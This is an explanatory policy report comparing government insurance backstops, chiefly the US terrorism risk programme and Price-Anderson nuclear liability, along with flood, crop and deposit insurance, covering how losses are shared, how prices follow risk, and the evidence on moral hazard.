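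Supporters of the programme reply that reinsurers returned because of it. In 2025, 69% of the reinsurance that insurers other than captives bought covered losses above their deductibles, where the Treasury would pay 80%. The association of state insurance regulators told the Treasury that private insurers would not reliably provide meaningful cover without the Act or something similar (NAIC 2026). The agreement among those who advised the Treasury is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them sell, buy or regulate insurance, and both sellers and buyers gain from free federal cover.

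Better evidence of what would happen without the Act comes from what insurers do when the programme's future is in doubt. When Congress was slow to renew the Act in earlier years, some businesses received policies whose terrorism cover would end if it expired. Insurers also commonly exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, even though the Treasury would share those losses. The law allows this if they exclude the same causes of loss in general, and nuclear reactors have a separate liability scheme. Insurers that avoid these attacks with 80% federal support would be very unlikely to cover them without any. Without the Act, private insurers might well have gone on covering ordinary bombings in most places, but cover for the largest attacks in the most crowded cities would probably have stayed scarce.

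### Raising insurers' share, renewal by renewal

Congress has renewed the programme four times and has gradually moved more of the loss to insurers.

| Law | Deductible, as a share of premiums | Federal share above it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 7% in 2003, rising to 15% in 2005 | 90% | None |
| 2005 | 17.5%, then 20% from 2007 | 90%, then 85% from 2007 | $50m, then $100m |
| 2007 | 20% | 85% | $100m |
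| 2015 | 20% | Falling to 80% by 2020 | Rising to $200m by 2020 |
| 2019 | 20% | 80% | $200m |

Insurers' share has kept rising since 2020 without any change in the law, because the deductible grows with premiums. The benchmark based on all deductibles rose from $48.5bn in 2024 to $58.7bn in 2026. The Treasury found no sign that any of these increases had disrupted the market.

Congress has had much less success raising flood insurance premiums. It raised the share of terrorism losses that insurers must bear in small steps over years, and the increases fell on them rather than on families who might lose a home. Insurers still paid no premium for the federal cover. A trade association of mutual insurers warned the Treasury that much higher deductibles would make terrorism cover a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers.

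The programme expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). A spokesman for the mutual insurers said the programme had supported a quarter-century of building "at no cost to the taxpayers". That is true of the money spent so far, but taxpayers have carried part of the risk of a very large attack throughout and have received nothing for it.

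The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). When the Treasury compared the House and Senate bills in June, neither changed how insurers and the government share losses. The House bill would also tighten the deadlines for certification (Recamara 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). By September the bills differed on "key thresholds" (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Newsroom America listed a House vote in the week of 7 December on a bill with the same title as the Senate's.

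Congress is acting a year early, largely because insurers and builders asked it to. Many policies and construction loans run past the end of 2027, so if Congress waited, insurers would have to start writing exclusions in case the programme lapses. No one in either chamber appears to have seriously tried to charge for the federal cover.

### Cyberattacks

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the Act covers cyber insurance if the insurer writes it in an eligible line. Insurers reported $5.7bn of premiums for this cover in 2025. At least 11% of the cyber insurance market falls outside the programme, mainly because insurers classify the policies as professional liability, which the Act excludes.

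A cyberattack is much harder to certify than a bombing. Most attackers want money, whereas the Act requires an effort to coerce the public or the government. It can take months to work out who was responsible, and the American Academy of Actuaries told the Treasury to expect a great deal of uncertainty after a major attack. The programme also pays only for losses that the policy itself covers, and insurers increasingly exclude attacks that foreign governments support, although the Act leaves out only wars that Congress has declared.

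The Treasury's modelling suggests that a certified cyberattack could still be expensive. In the Ashburn scenario, insured losses were $14.6bn, including $12.9bn of cyber losses, and the Treasury would pay about $4.8bn before recovering it. Another model simulated a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system and locks users out of their data. Across 61 insurers' policies, losses were zero in a 1-in-50 year, $3.3bn in a 1-in-100 year and $49.2bn in a 1-in-1,000 year. These estimates rest on very little experience, since no real cyberattack has caused insured losses close to that scale.

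The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, argues that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure. It wants Congress to create a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, told the Treasury that the cyber market was still developing and had no shortage like the one after September 2001, which implies that the need for such a programme is not yet clear. A separate programme could drop the requirement to identify the attackers' motive, which would make payment more predictable. But it would also cover ordinary criminal attacks, which are far more common than terrorism and which companies can do much more to prevent. Free federal cover would therefore weaken the incentive for good security much more than it does for terrorism.

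## Nuclear liability under the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 the federal government promised to pay most of the damage from a serious accident at a nuclear power station. By the end of 1982 the owners of large reactors had taken over that obligation. If an accident at one plant costs more than its private insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors in the country must help pay the victims. These charges fall on the firms that take the risk, unlike the surcharge that would follow a terrorist attack. No one has a legal duty to pay for damage above about $16.3bn.

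### The 1957 bargain

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few wanted to enter without insurance. Insurers had little basis for setting a price because there were few reactors and no record of accidents. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15m of liability cover. By forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, they were able to offer $60m. A severe accident could still have cost far more, and power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out unless the law limited their liability.

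The Price-Anderson Act limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560m, worth about $5bn in 2019 money. A reactor's owner had to buy $60m of private cover, and the government promised to pay the next $500m, an arrangement known as an indemnity. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain these terms in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

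Victims lost the right to sue for more than the cap, but in return they can claim more easily. The cover pays on behalf of anyone legally responsible, so a person harmed because of a faulty valve can claim from the reactor's owner without suing the valve's maker. Since 1966 owners have had to give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so a claimant has to prove the injury, the financial loss and the cause, but not that anyone was at fault. Victims cannot easily insure themselves against losses the cap leaves uncovered, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

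The government charged reactor owners for its indemnity at a rate of $30 a year per 1,000 kilowatts of licensed thermal capacity. The fee for a reactor licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, was therefore $90,000 a year. An owner who installed a second emergency cooling system paid the same as one who neglected the first, so the fee gave owners no financial incentive to take precautions.

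The fee was also low. At $90,000 a year for $500m of indemnity, it covered the expected cost only if an accident used up the full amount no more than once in about 5,600 years of operation. Private insurers judged the risk to be much higher.

### How reactor owners replaced the government

In 1965 Congress decided that each extra dollar of private cover would reduce the federal indemnity by a dollar. It made a larger change in 1975, when it added a second layer of cover. If an accident exhausted the plant's private insurance, the owner of every large reactor would pay up to $5m per reactor. The legal term for this payment is a retrospective premium, because owners pay it only after an accident.

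Each new reactor added $5m to the second layer and took $5m off the government's share. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' $400m and the insurers' $160m added up to the $560m cap, which left nothing for the government to pay below it.

| Year | Private insurance | Owners' assessments | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60m | None | $500m | $560m |
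| 1982 | $160m | $400m | None | $560m |
| 1988 | $200m | $7.1bn | None | $7.3bn |
| 2020 | $450m | $12.9bn | None | $13.4bn |
| 2025 | $500m | $15.8bn | None | $16.3bn |

Inflation had meanwhile cut the real value of the $560m cap from about $5bn in 1957 to less than $1.5bn in 1982, in 2019 dollars. Congress responded in 1988 by raising the maximum assessment from $5m to $63m per reactor and tying it to inflation.

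Nearly all of this growth came from reactor owners' promises to pay for one another's accidents. Private insurers' original $60m was worth $546m in 2019 money, more than the $500m they offer today.

According to the NRC's report to Congress, federal indemnity for large operating reactors was "effectively eliminated" in 1982, but descriptions of the Act often miss this change. Trout, writing about insurance for AI developers, describes the Act as providing a government backstop for excess losses, which was true in 1957 but is no longer true of large reactors. The Congressional Research Service also describes the NRC as protecting owners against damage awards above the limit.

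In 1975 Congress promised to review any accident whose damage exceeded the liability cap and to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. A 1988 amendment requires the president to send Congress an estimate of the damage, a plan for full compensation and suggested sources of funding. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that this is neither an indemnity nor a guarantee. The Act doesn't name a source of funds, so a future Congress could use taxes, charge the industry again or pay victims only part of what they lost. The promise is an implicit backstop, like the expectation of relief after a flood.

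The explicit federal indemnity still covers reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity, including those at universities. It may become important again because NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Since each reactor falls below the threshold, the whole plant would need at most $74m of private insurance, and its owner would pay nothing towards accidents elsewhere. The government would pay the remaining claims up to $560m. This would restore most of the 1957 indemnity for a 462-megawatt power station. The NRC has been studying whether such plants should carry more cover.

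### Who pays after an accident

Each site with a large reactor must now carry $500m of private cover. If damages from an accident exceed that, owners owe up to $158m for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. A 5% surcharge applies if the money runs short, bringing the maximum to $165.9m per reactor.

Suppose a company that owns one reactor has an accident that causes $10bn of claims. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500m. Reactor owners split the other $9.5bn at $100m per reactor, so a company with 20 reactors owes $2bn. The company that had the accident owes $100m in assessments, the same as any other owner of a single reactor.

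Victims would have to wait for much of this money. No owner has to pay more than $24.7m a year per reactor, so collecting $100m per reactor would take more than four years, and collecting the maximum would take nearly seven. The limit is meant to keep the owners solvent. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated from the accounts of a sample of owners that owners could afford between $20m and $50m a year per reactor, and that smaller companies might struggle to pay more.

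Defaults by owners are a further weakness, since the insurers' pool would advance only $30m to cover missed payments after one accident. The scheme also shrinks when reactors close. The United States had 110 in 1996, and each closure reduces the money available by up to $166m.

The owners' layer has never paid a claim. The largest test of the Act so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began on 28 March 1979. After the governor advised some people living within five miles to leave, the insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours and advanced families money for food, lodging and travel. They eventually paid $42m in compensation and $29m in legal and other expenses, a total of $71m, which was less than half of the $160m of private cover that the plant then carried.

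That is a good record for prompt payment, but it is weak evidence about a severe release of radiation, because the accident released very little and had no detectable effect on health. Owners of five plants have modelled their worst accidents for licence renewals. Their estimates of off-site costs ranged from $6bn at one of the Nine Mile Point reactors in rural New York to $56.8bn at Fermi 2 in Michigan, more than three times the cap.

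The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $200bn of damage, by a broad count that includes replacement electricity and lost reputation. Japan did not cap the liability of the plant's owner, TEPCO, but the company could not pay the full amount, so the government set up a body with 5 trillion yen of state bonds, about $60bn, to help compensate victims. Removing the American cap would therefore not remove the need for a backstop after an accident on that scale, because the plant's owner would run out of assets long before it had paid everyone.

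### What the cap is worth

A cap on liability works like free insurance for losses above the cap. The subsidy to the plant owner is worth what an insurer would charge for that cover. Nobody sells it, so economists have had to estimate the price, and their estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the best-known estimate of the subsidy in 1990. They used what insurers charged for the small amounts of cover they sold to infer the cost of insuring much larger losses, and put the subsidy at about $60m per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22m after Congress raised the liability cap in 1988. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and reduced the later figure to about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 study of nuclear power put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity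 from a new plant.

The answer is hard to determine mainly because it depends on the chance of accidents worse than any the country has had. The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report (1975) put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred a chance of about 1 in 400 from insurers' premiums, and a 1992 NRC study of actual events that found the insurers had been closer to the truth.

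Premiums are only a rough guide to how likely insurers think a large loss is. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. For $500m of cover, that equals the expected loss if the insurer pays the full amount once in about 450 years. But the pool puts roughly three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and, after ten years, returns whatever claims have not used. Owners got back 70% of what they paid in 2008. With a refund of that size, the same premium implies one full loss in about 1,500 years. The premium also has to cover small claims and compensate insurers for taking an unfamiliar risk, so they may expect a full loss even less often.

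A fifty-fold disagreement about the odds of an accident is enough to explain most of the disagreement about the subsidy. The Fermi 2 study put the chance of its $56.8bn accident at about 1 in 139,000 a year. The table shows the expected cost above today's liability cap for that accident and for one as costly as Fukushima, at that probability and at a probability fifty times higher.

| Damage | 1 in 139,000 a year | Fifty times as likely |
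|---|---|---|
| $56.8bn | $0.3m | $15m |
| $200bn | $1.3m | $66m |

These figures are average annual costs per reactor, and they span about the same range as the published estimates. A private insurer would also charge for capital, so the low estimates may be reasonable for the cap's average cost to the public but still understate what it saves owners.

This also helps explain why the industry insists it could not build reactors without a cap that may be worth only $600,000 a year. That average matters little to a power company, but its directors and lenders care a great deal about a small chance of owing $100bn. Owners also need a limit before they will agree to pay for each other's accidents. John Quattrocchi of American Nuclear Insurers asked senators in 2002 how many utilities would accept responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country if their liability had no limit.

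### Why an owner takes care

The liability premium gives owners only a modest reason to be careful. The insurers inspect sites and adjust the premium for a plant's operating record, and Trout reports that these adjustments match the NRC's findings fairly well. But the size of a reactor and the population around it usually affect the premium more. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so one careful owner can do little to increase it. Even a 20% discount would save only about $220,000 a year, a small sum for a company that runs a nuclear plant.

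The assessment is an even weaker incentive for an individual owner. If extra care by the owner of a single reactor would prevent $1bn of claims in the second layer, that owner saves about $10.5m and the other owners save the rest. California's insurers faced the same problem when they shared the FAIR Plan's losses. The owner saves nothing by preventing claims above the cap. The NRC concedes in its report that this creates some moral hazard, because an owner may owe the same after a very large release as after a smaller one.

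Owners' strongest financial incentive to avoid accidents comes from losses the Act does not cover, such as damage to the plant itself. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973m, almost fourteen times what the insurers spent on claims from the public. An owner also loses money whenever a reactor stops. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells about $6.7m of electricity a week, so a week's shutdown costs roughly as much as six years of liability premiums.

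Owners can also insure against these losses, which would normally weaken their incentive to prevent them. After Three Mile Island, they set up two institutions that limit this effect. One is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in December 1979, which sends teams of specialists, many of them from other power companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows chief executives how theirs compare, but keeps the grades from the public.

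The other institution is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. It pays for damage to members' plants and for some of the cost of long shutdowns. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection can cost an owner money before anything has gone wrong. NEIL also reinsures part of the public liability cover, 27% of it in 2019, so the owners have a collective stake in the first layer as well as the second.

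The government's fee varied only with reactor size, whereas INPO's grades depend on how people run the plant. An engineer from another plant can judge whether a control room is sloppy, which an official could not learn from a price formula. The engineer's employer also has a good reason to want an honest assessment, because that company would help pay for an accident there and would probably face new rules, or even a shutdown, afterward.

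Sharing losses does not always make members of a pool monitor each other, as the collapse of Ohio's deposit insurance fund showed. Monitoring was easier for nuclear owners because there were few of them and, in the 1980s, most sold electricity in their own territories, so they could share information without helping a competitor. They also knew that the NRC could close a plant if INPO's private warnings failed.

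### The evidence on safety

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Since Three Mile Island, the country's large reactors have together run for more than 4,000 years without another meltdown. If each reactor's chance of serious core damage were still 1 in 400 a year, about ten such accidents would have been expected.

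The Rasmussen figure was probably far too low for the reactors of the 1970s, but it looks more plausible today. The NRC's report to Congress gives a 5% chance of core damage over ten years. If that covers all 94 reactors operating when the report appeared, it comes to about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. The operating record is consistent with this rate but cannot confirm it, because 4,000 reactor-years without an accident would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 in 3,000.

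The contribution of INPO and NEIL to the improvement is much harder to determine, because the NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and owners learned from experience. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no plants outside it for comparison.

The two systems also worked on the same plants at the same time. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO then wrote to the owner's board, harshly criticising the company's management, and how its top executives soon left. INPO's letter seems to have mattered, but it might have had little effect if the plant had still been running. The response to Fukushima also involved both the industry and the NRC. The industry proposed keeping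 extra backup equipment at plants and at two national centres. The NRC accepted the idea and in 2019 turned many of the new measures into binding rules.

Neither NRC regulation nor INPO oversight is reliable on its own. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the owner delay an inspection that required an earlier shutdown, and INPO had not caught the problem. The cost of a shutdown usually encourages good maintenance, but here it gave the owner a reason to delay the inspection.

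Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure has not made nuclear plants less safe overall. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that power companies sold during electricity deregulation with those that stayed under regulated ownership. Owners of the sold reactors kept more of the profit from running without interruption. Safety at these reactors did not deteriorate, and some measures improved. This supports the idea that the prospect of losing money in shutdowns encourages owners to operate safely, though events such as unplanned shutdowns are only a rough guide to the chance of a meltdown.

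### Renewal until 2065

Congress has always given the Act an expiry date, but it applies only to new reactors, and existing ones keep their coverage for as long as they operate. In 2021 the NRC recommended a ten-year renewal so that Congress could reconsider the terms as new kinds of reactor appeared and old ones closed. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

A long extension gives investors in new plants certainty, which a programme like federal flood insurance, with its frequent short renewals, does not offer. But deadlines have also been useful, because Congress used the renewals of 1975, 1988 and 2005 to create the owners' layer or to increase what owners must pay. The assessments on large reactors will keep rising with inflation until 2065 without another vote, but the $560m limit for small reactors is not indexed. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, that limit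 will be worth about $210m in today's money when the Act expires.

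## What the seven programmes have in common and where they differ

The table has eight rows because Citizens and the FAIR Plan, though both are insurers of last resort, work too differently to share one.

| Programme | Who joins | Who pays for a shortfall | Does the price follow risk? | What the insured retains | Measured moral hazard | What happened on repricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal flood insurance | Owners in towns with building rules; many mortgage holders must | Policyholders, then taxpayers | Since 2021, under a rate cap | Damage above $250,000; living costs | None in household surveys, but more people in flood-prone counties | Raised in 2012, mostly reversed for main homes in 2014 |
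| Citizens (Florida) | Owners without a private offer close to its price | Its customers, then other insurance customers | Partly, under a rate cap | A deductible | Not measured | Frozen in 2007; gradual rises since 2021 have held |
| FAIR Plan (California) | Owners whom private insurers refuse | Private insurers and their customers | Loosely before 2026 | Most losses other than fire | Not measured | Average rise of 29.1% in October 2026 |
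| Flood Re (UK) | Homes that insurers choose to pass on | All home insurers, by levy | No, it follows the tax band | Often a small excess | Not measured | Higher prices for costly homes since 2025 |
| Crop insurance | Farmers who choose to, at about a third of the premium | Taxpayers | Yes, but the subsidy shrinks the differences | The first 15–50% of the crop | Heat damages insured crops more | Subsidies rose in 1980, 1994, 2000 and 2025 |
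| Deposit insurance | Nearly all banks | Banks; taxpayers for the thrifts | Flat for decades, now partly | The owners' capital | Large | Risk-based after 1991, then free for most banks until 2007 |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers must offer it; businesses may decline | The Treasury, then business policyholders | No charge for the federal share | 20% of premiums, then 20% of further losses | Some, among insurers | Insurers' share rose in steps to 2020 |
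| Nuclear liability | All owners of large reactors | All the owners, up to a cap | Barely | Lost sales and part of the damage to the plant | None visible | Owners replaced the government by 1982 |

A programme may create moral hazard even if no one has measured it. Brookings' *Inviting Danger* (2021) explains that the effect is hard to measure in federal programmes because they are scattered across government and mix worthy aims, such as protecting vulnerable people, with bad incentives.

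### Where cover changed behaviour

Moral hazard was largest among banks and thrifts. Their owners could lose only the capital they had invested, and deposit insurance premiums did not vary with risk. Banks and thrifts could also grow within months by offering depositors slightly more interest, whereas a farmer cannot double the size of a farm that quickly.

Limited liability and flat premiums explain the nuclear record poorly. Reactor owners have limited liability, the law caps what they owe the public, and their premiums barely reflect how well they run the plant. Yet their plants became more reliable, partly because an accident destroys something the owner values, whereas the thrifts that gambled most had nothing left to lose. Reactor owners also cannot add reactors quickly. Banks paid a flat premium for decades with little visible harm, as long as a bank licence was valuable. The damage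 came when owners with limited liability and flat premiums had also lost their own stake and could still raise insured money at will.

The terrorism programme falls in between. Trout cites evidence that it creates moral hazard among American insurers compared with similar programmes in other rich countries. Insurers get the federal layer free, but they must first cover a large deductible.

Householders are at the other extreme. *Insurance, public assistance, and household flood risk reduction* reports a telephone survey of 1,849 household decision-makers in flood-prone areas of Austria, England and Romania, which have very different insurance systems. Insured households had generally done more to reduce their risk, perhaps because of premium discounts and advice from insurers, or because cautious people both buy insurance and protect their homes, as in the German surveys. Insured families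 still have reason to reduce their risk, because if their house floods they lose far more than the insurer repays and may be in danger.

Farmers also have a livelihood at stake, yet heat damages insured crops more than uninsured ones. The difference from flood insurance is probably that crop insurance covers the harvest, which a farmer's care protects, while flood insurance does not pay for months of temporary housing.

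The finding that more people live in flood-prone counties once federal cover is available is harder to reconcile with the claim that households show little moral hazard. Trout separates care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. A family may look after its house carefully and still live on a floodplain only because the insurance is cheap. The claim holds for care but is doubtful for where households live.

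Experts foresaw this before the flood programme existed. In 1966, a government task force under the geographer Gilbert White warned that flood insurance should be "used expertly or not at all", because premiums that did not reflect the risk would encourage building on floodplains (Knowles and Kunreuther, *Troubled Waters*, 2014).

Knowles and Kunreuther nevertheless doubt that cheap insurance tempted many people into danger, because so few bought it. In some ZIP codes on the New Jersey coast, fewer than 15% of owners had cover in 2010. The median policy lasted two to four years, although people stayed in a home for seven on average. This is a good argument against blaming the insurance but a weaker one against blaming disaster relief, since some of those without a policy may have been counting on relief.

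### Low prices without careless customers

A programme can lose a lot of money even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose it insures a million houses, each with an expected loss of $2,000 a year, and charges $1,200 for each. It loses $800m a year on average. If insurance also makes owners a little careless, so that expected losses rise by 5%, it loses another $100m, and eight-ninths of the total deficit still comes from the low price.

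The federal flood programme has borrowed tens of billions of dollars, yet household surveys found no moral hazard. A programme can lose money by charging too little even when its customers are careful, so a deficit is poor evidence of carelessness.

The two problems also need different remedies. Increasing every premium in the example to $2,000 would close most of the deficit but give nobody a reason to raise a house above the flood line. A programme that kept the average premium at $1,200 but took $500 off for a raised house would reward the precaution and still lose money. Paying each farmer a fixed subsidy instead of a percentage of the premium would have much the same effect in crop insurance.

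Deposit insurance is the exception, because the low price and the bad behaviour reinforced each other. The flat premium was worth most to the thrifts that took the most risk, and it let them take in more deposits, whereas a householder with underpriced insurance still has only one house to insure.

### Why raising the price is so hard

People who benefit from underpriced cover know it, but most of those who pay for it do not. GAO projected that federal flood premiums would fall $2.3bn short of the full price in 2026, with 52% of policies already fully priced. If the programme has 4.5 million policies, the shortfall averages about $1,100 a year for each policy still below the full price. If taxpayers eventually cover it, the average American household will pay less than $20. In Britain, Flood Re's levy adds about £8 to a home insurance policy, too little for many people to complain to a politician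 about, and provides about £450 for each home it supports.

Policyholders face a price rise at their next renewal, but the cost of keeping prices low comes later, and after Florida's rate freeze it never came.

When a premium subsidy ends, owners face higher premiums and their houses lose value, because house prices come to include the subsidy, as they did under Flood Re. Current owners may have paid for the subsidy when they bought their houses, so they have a fair complaint, which gets stronger the longer the subsidy lasts.

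Senator Cassidy (2026) of Louisiana and colleagues wrote to FEMA in February that flood premiums had risen in every state under the new pricing method. They cited FEMA's estimate that about 77% of policyholders now pay more than they otherwise would have, and argued that the increases threaten the programme by driving customers out. The number of policies has fallen, so there is a trade-off between charging for risk and keeping customers. But by FEMA's calculations most of those customers had been paying less than their risk cost, so the senator and his colleagues are using the size of the old underpricing as an argument for keeping it.

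When a fund is healthy, the pressure is to cut premiums. Congress exempted most banks from deposit insurance premiums in the 1990s, and the FDIC proposed new cuts in June 2026. Premiums tend to fall after calm years, and raising them meets resistance after bad years, even though the losses have just shown that they were too low.

### Which rules lasted

Most of the increases that lasted took effect without a further vote. The 1975 nuclear law replaced federal money with owners' money as each new large reactor joined. Florida wrote its yearly increases into law in advance, and Congress also set the timetable in advance for the 2015 rise in insurers' share of terrorism losses. The 2012 flood law, however, required some home buyers to pay the full price at once, and Congress soon eased that requirement.

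Setting a rule at the start does not always protect it from later repeal. Florida required Citizens to charge high premiums from its creation in 2002, but dropped the requirement in 2007 after private premiums soared. Congress made crop insurance effectively compulsory in 1994, farmers objected, and the requirement lasted a year. Flood Re has had its 2039 end date from the beginning, but the date has not yet cost anyone anything, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it will last.

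Who pays seems to matter more than when legislators wrote the rule. The terrorism and nuclear increases fell on firms that wanted a federal backstop or a cap on their liability in return. They were also easy to accept because most of the money is due only after a disaster that has not happened. Such charges can be collected after a disaster. Florida's storm charge lasted eight years, and California's insurers paid $1bn after the Los Angeles fires. But collection fails when the disaster ruins the firms that owe the money, as happened with the thrifts' insurer in the 1980s.

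Mutual liability has a mixed record. It helped get nuclear owners to inspect each other's plants, but it did not get Ohio's deposit fund to restrain its weakest member, and it gives California's insurers a reason to sell less. Sharing losses encourages care when the members are few, can judge each other's work and cannot easily leave.

### What governments pay without a programme

People have rarely been left to bear their own losses, though critics often compare backstops with a world in which they are. According to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Congress helped merchants in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, as early as 1803 by suspending their bond payments after a fire. President Grover Cleveland vetoed relief for a Texas drought in 1887, arguing that it would encourage people to expect "paternal care". But federal spending rose from 6.2% of the damage from Hurricane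 Diane in 1955 to about 75% of the damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013). Most of that money goes to local governments, and the grants to householders are small.

In *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) tested whether this relief stops people from insuring. They matched American flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011 with federal grants and loans to households. Simply comparing the two would mislead, because places with more insurance need less aid. The study therefore needed something that changes aid without otherwise affecting the demand for insurance. Their 2013 study of Florida used politics, since presidents give more aid in election years and in closely fought counties.

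"Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?" found that receiving grants reduced average cover by $4,000 to $5,000 the following year. That is more than the average grant of $2,984, but only about 3% of average cover, which must therefore be around $150,000. The average flood claim of the past decade was $88,700, so most families who cut their cover by that much would still have enough for their losses. Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect.

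The number of people with insurance did not fall either, probably because the government requires many recipients of aid to buy a policy. The same requirement may explain why *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2% more policies in a county the year after a payout. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that larger federal grants for cleaning up and rebuilding infrastructure, which do not require householders to buy insurance, reduced the share of households with flood insurance.

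These studies measure what happens after aid arrives. They say less about people who have never had any but expect it.

*Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Flood Insurance* (Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues, 2013) examines expectations of government relief by comparing Austria with Germany. Austria has had a permanent catastrophe fund since 1966, which normally pays 20% to 30% of a household's damage. Germany had no such fund and decided on relief after each flood. It was sometimes generous, as in 2002, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder promised €400m during an election campaign.

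Suppose a flood costs an uninsured family €100,000. In one country the state always pays €25,000, while in another it pays the full loss one time in four and otherwise nothing. The average payment is the same, but a cautious family has more reason to buy insurance in the second country, because without it they have a 75% chance of bearing the whole loss.

The working paper *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance* (2010) tested whether expecting government relief reduces demand for insurance. It used a 2006 telephone survey in areas of Tyrol and Upper Bavaria that had flooded the year before, asking people what they would pay for full cover against natural hazards. People who saw flood relief as the government's job offered less, and this difference was larger in Austria, as the theory predicts. The evidence is thin, because only 223 of 523 households gave usable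 answers and the offers were hypothetical. CCCA (2025) puts the share of Austrian households with flood insurance at only 10% to 25%. It lists expected government compensation as one reason, alongside unaffordable premiums and people underestimating the risk.

Leaving government compensation uncertain does not remove the problem. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which both certain and risky government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance. Low take-up of insurance also increases the pressure for relief. Garbarino et al. (2024) describe governments that feel compelled to pay because only a minority of households have cover.

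Charity hazard therefore seems to be real, but small where grants are small and recipients must insure. Kousky and colleagues warn that larger grants could have different effects. Aid may also discourage governments from preparing for disasters. The Cato Institute cites a study of 5,089 disasters in 81 developing countries that found past foreign aid weakened recipients' incentive to take protective measures.

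### Moss, Priest and whether the state can insure well

George Priest, a Yale law professor, argues in *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* (1996) that governments are inherently bad insurers. Insurance, he says, reduces risk by pooling independent losses, charging risky customers more and leaving part of the loss with the customer. A private insurer that does these things badly loses money, but a government must accept almost everyone, is reluctant to charge citizens different prices and wants to please claimants. In Priest's view, government insurance is mostly redistribution, often towards the riskiest activities.

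Priest's examples come from two official reviews of farm disaster aid. Under the rules, a farmer with crop insurance who lost everything should have received about 42% of the crop's expected value. But committees that included local farmers decided what counted as a normal harvest. One Florida orchard that grossed $26,833 in a normal year received $51,000 after Hurricane Andrew. A Missouri farmer received $200,000 after the 1993 floods for a property that had cost $138,000 three weeks earlier, including the house and equipment.

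David Moss of Harvard Business School thinks critics see moral hazard everywhere and treat it as incurable. In *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, Moss (2008) points out that opponents made the same objection to limited liability for shareholders in 1830 and to deposit insurance in 1933. Both proved broadly successful, in his view because creditors monitored the companies and supervisors monitored the banks. Moss accepts that protection without such monitoring can do grave harm, and cites the thrifts, which Congress deregulated while increasing their insurance.

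Moss's test fits the table well. Reactor owners have inspectors from rival companies, and their record is good. Towns in the flood programme have a building code, but up to 42% of buildings do not fully comply. The thrifts also had supervisors, but officials were unwilling to act, and Priest's account of political pressure explains that better than Moss's.

Priest is less convincing when he suggests that private insurers would do better if the government withdrew. Knowles and Kunreuther date the private retreat from flood insurance to the Mississippi floods of 1927 and 1928, forty years before the federal programme began. Relief was then too small to explain why insurers stayed away. FEMA's new pricing method has also shown that a public insurer can calculate a price for each house, though Congress delays charging it. Priest's most striking examples of abuse come from free disaster aid, which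 governments tend to provide when they have no insurance programme.

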